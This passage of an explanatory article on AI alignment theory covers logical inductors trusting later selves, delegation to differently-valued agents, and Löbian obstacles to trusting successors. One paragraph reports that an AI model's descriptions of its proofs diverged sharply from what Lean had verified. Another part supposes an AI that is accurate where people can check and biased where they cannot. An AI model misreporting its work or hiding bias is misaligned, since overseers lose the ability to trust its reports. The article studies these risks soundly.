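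Suppose the claims to which a reasoner later assigns probability 0.9 are true 90% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time on some rare class of questions. If a fast program could pick out those questions, a trader would profit from the error until the market corrected it. If picking them out takes longer than any trader can run, the error can persist. Someone with more computing power could gain by overruling the later self on those questions, but the earlier self could not, because it can't tell which questions they are. A bounded agent can therefore be right to trust a later self that makes systematic errors, as long as the agent couldn't have found and used the pattern itself.

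In one respect, an inductor trusts its later self more than total trust requires. A continuous weight can pick out the cases where the later price is very close to 0.75, and within those cases the inductor's estimate must also be about 0.75. Total trust would let you keep treating Alice's 75% as 70%, but an inductor can't keep discounting its own later prices like this. Total trust, as the weaker condition, is therefore most useful between different reasoners.

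### One inductor for people and one for AI

In *what comes with cheap math* (2026), Demski describes about two months of work with Anson Berns on when the inductor that models human progress should trust the one that models AI progress. They translated the results on total trust into this setting to get a criterion, then looked at ways of building a trustworthy AI inductor. Berns concentrated on negative results and Demski on positive ones. Demski also hopes the model will help with giving an AI feedback on moral questions that people are uncertain about.

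For many years, Demski looked for decision procedures that would be trustworthy across the widest possible range of problems, especially by combining updateless decision theory with learning. He says on his MATS page that he has given this lower priority so he can model something closer to practice at the leading AI companies. The agents in the new work update on what they learn. Demski describes the older approach on another mentoring page, where he starts with the simpler case of an agent trusting itself and puts more weight on applicants knowing updateless decision theory than logical induction.

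Demski lists the drawbacks of this simplification. The agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the model leaves out self-fulfilling predictions. It also covers only outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal for training an AI, and not whether the trained AI will pursue that goal.

The work was still in draft when Demski released it. He and Berns used AI models, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to develop the arguments and check them in Lean. Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs or theorem statements, and several times he found a large gap between the AI's descriptions of its results and what Lean had verified. He published the chats and summaries so that others could join in, and planned to write up the results himself once he understood them.

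One inductor could learn how reliable another is. Suppose, for example, that people can see the AI's prices and later find that nine in ten of the sentences it prices at 0.9 are true. A trader in the human market can buy such sentences whenever they cost less than 0.85 there and gain at least 0.05 per share on average. If the answers arrive soon enough, the human market can't keep its prices that low. People would come to trust the AI on these questions because of its record, even though it isn't a later version of themselves.

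The record is much weaker evidence of accuracy on questions that people never manage to answer. Suppose one AI is accurate on everything, and another is accurate on whatever people can check and biased on the rest. Both will have the same record unless logical relations between the checkable and uncheckable questions expose the bias. Moral questions may well be uncheckable, which would make them a hard case for the programme.

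*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of total trust to agents with different values, as people and AIs may have. Suppose the expert in the earlier bet is perfectly calibrated but receives a private commission of 0.1 whenever it takes the bet. It will then bet whenever its probability is above 0.5, although you would want it to wait for 0.6. If it always says 0.9 or 0.1, the commission changes nothing and deferring still gains 0.15. If it sometimes says 0.55, it will take the bet and you will lose 0.05 each time.

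You would have to rule out all such cases to hand over every decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that this requires nearly perfect alignment if the range of possible decisions is rich enough. The agent would have to share all the preferences between acts that you would have after taking into account what it believes and wants. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less alignment, because the agent's better information can outweigh its different aims.

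They add that an AI may face different decisions from the ones you would have faced. It might find opportunities you would have missed, or enter high-stakes negotiations you would never have started. You could therefore totally trust an AI on any given problem and still do better by not delegating, if delegation leads to worse problems.

### Whether the theorems assume the trust they should explain

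One can object that these results are circular. If a theorem assumes that an agent is confident in its later choices, it is no surprise that the agent leaves them alone. Faith in Joint Argmax is open to this objection because it requires the agent to value its later choice as highly as the best action it can name. Total trust has a related weakness. Someone who wrongly believes that a swindler is well calibrated totally trusts the swindler, and the equivalence theorem then implies that they will prefer to let the swindler decide. The theorem concerns what a person should do given their beliefs, even if those beliefs are foolish.

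Demski replies that nobody can prove a system safe without making assumptions, and that researchers should instead track the assumptions they need and connect them rigorously to the conclusion. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he also prefers proving properties of a whole system to proving that every action satisfies some safety condition.

This is a good answer to the demand for a proof without assumptions, but it doesn't show that every theorem avoids circularity. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors clearly isn't circular, because it derives trust from only the assumption that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits. The equivalence theorem assumes trust in someone's estimates, which a track record can partly test, and its conclusion extends to decisions that nobody has faced yet. The assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax is much closer to the conclusion it supports, so it needs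 a separate justification, such as a long record of good choices.

Demski warns in *what comes with cheap math* that it is easy to fudge a result by adding assumptions. A computer proof checker such as Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions model the world well.

### Proving that later proofs will exist

An agent can also gain some trust in its successors without giving up proof. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor studies a program that has to answer either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. Payor calls a program good if every program in all its chains of successors accepts the chocolate, which is what the designer wants.

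The obvious design accepts the chocolate and accepts Y if the theory T proves that Y is good. This program can't accept a copy of itself. With □S for "T proves S", proving that the program is good requires proving, for every Y:

□good(Y) → good(Y).

This is the Löbian obstacle again, because T could prove all these conditionals only if it proved that every program is good, including programs that refuse chocolate.

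Payor changes the definition of a good program. Under the new definition, X is good′ if it accepts the chocolate and if, for every successor Y that it accepts, T proves that Y is good′. The definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about what T proves, and a standard construction in logic allows this. The redesigned program accepts Y if □good′(Y). To show that this program is itself good′, T now has to prove, for every Y:

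□good′(Y) → □good′(Y).

This is trivially true, so the program accepts a copy of itself. It doesn't need to identify future successors in advance, only to establish that each one it accepts will come with a proof. The new program also accepts the old design and every successor that the old design accepted.

However, T doesn't prove that every program in the chain will accept the chocolate. That conclusion also requires assuming that whatever T proves is true, so that any successor proved good′ really is good′. The designer can make this assumption from outside, but the program can't derive it. Payor's method lets the program approve its successor without first justifying its trust in T.

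The program still rejects some harmless successors. Suppose another program accepts Y if T proves that T proves that Y is good′. If T is sound, this program is just as safe. To accept it, Payor's program would need a proof of □□good′(Y) → □good′(Y) for every Y. If Y refuses chocolate, Löb's theorem shows that T could prove this implication only if it also proved its own inconsistency. Payor calls the solution brittle and says that another forum user had proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

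A commenter suggested accepting a small risk at each step, as long as the risks shrink quickly enough. For example, if the chance of failure is at most 0.5% at the first succession and that limit halves at each later one, the total risk never exceeds 1%. Payor agreed that a realistic setting might call for probabilities, but asked why anyone should trust the probability distribution on the questions that matter for safety. Logical induction was the best approach Payor knew of, and it guarantees only that any bad distortions of the probabilities are finite.
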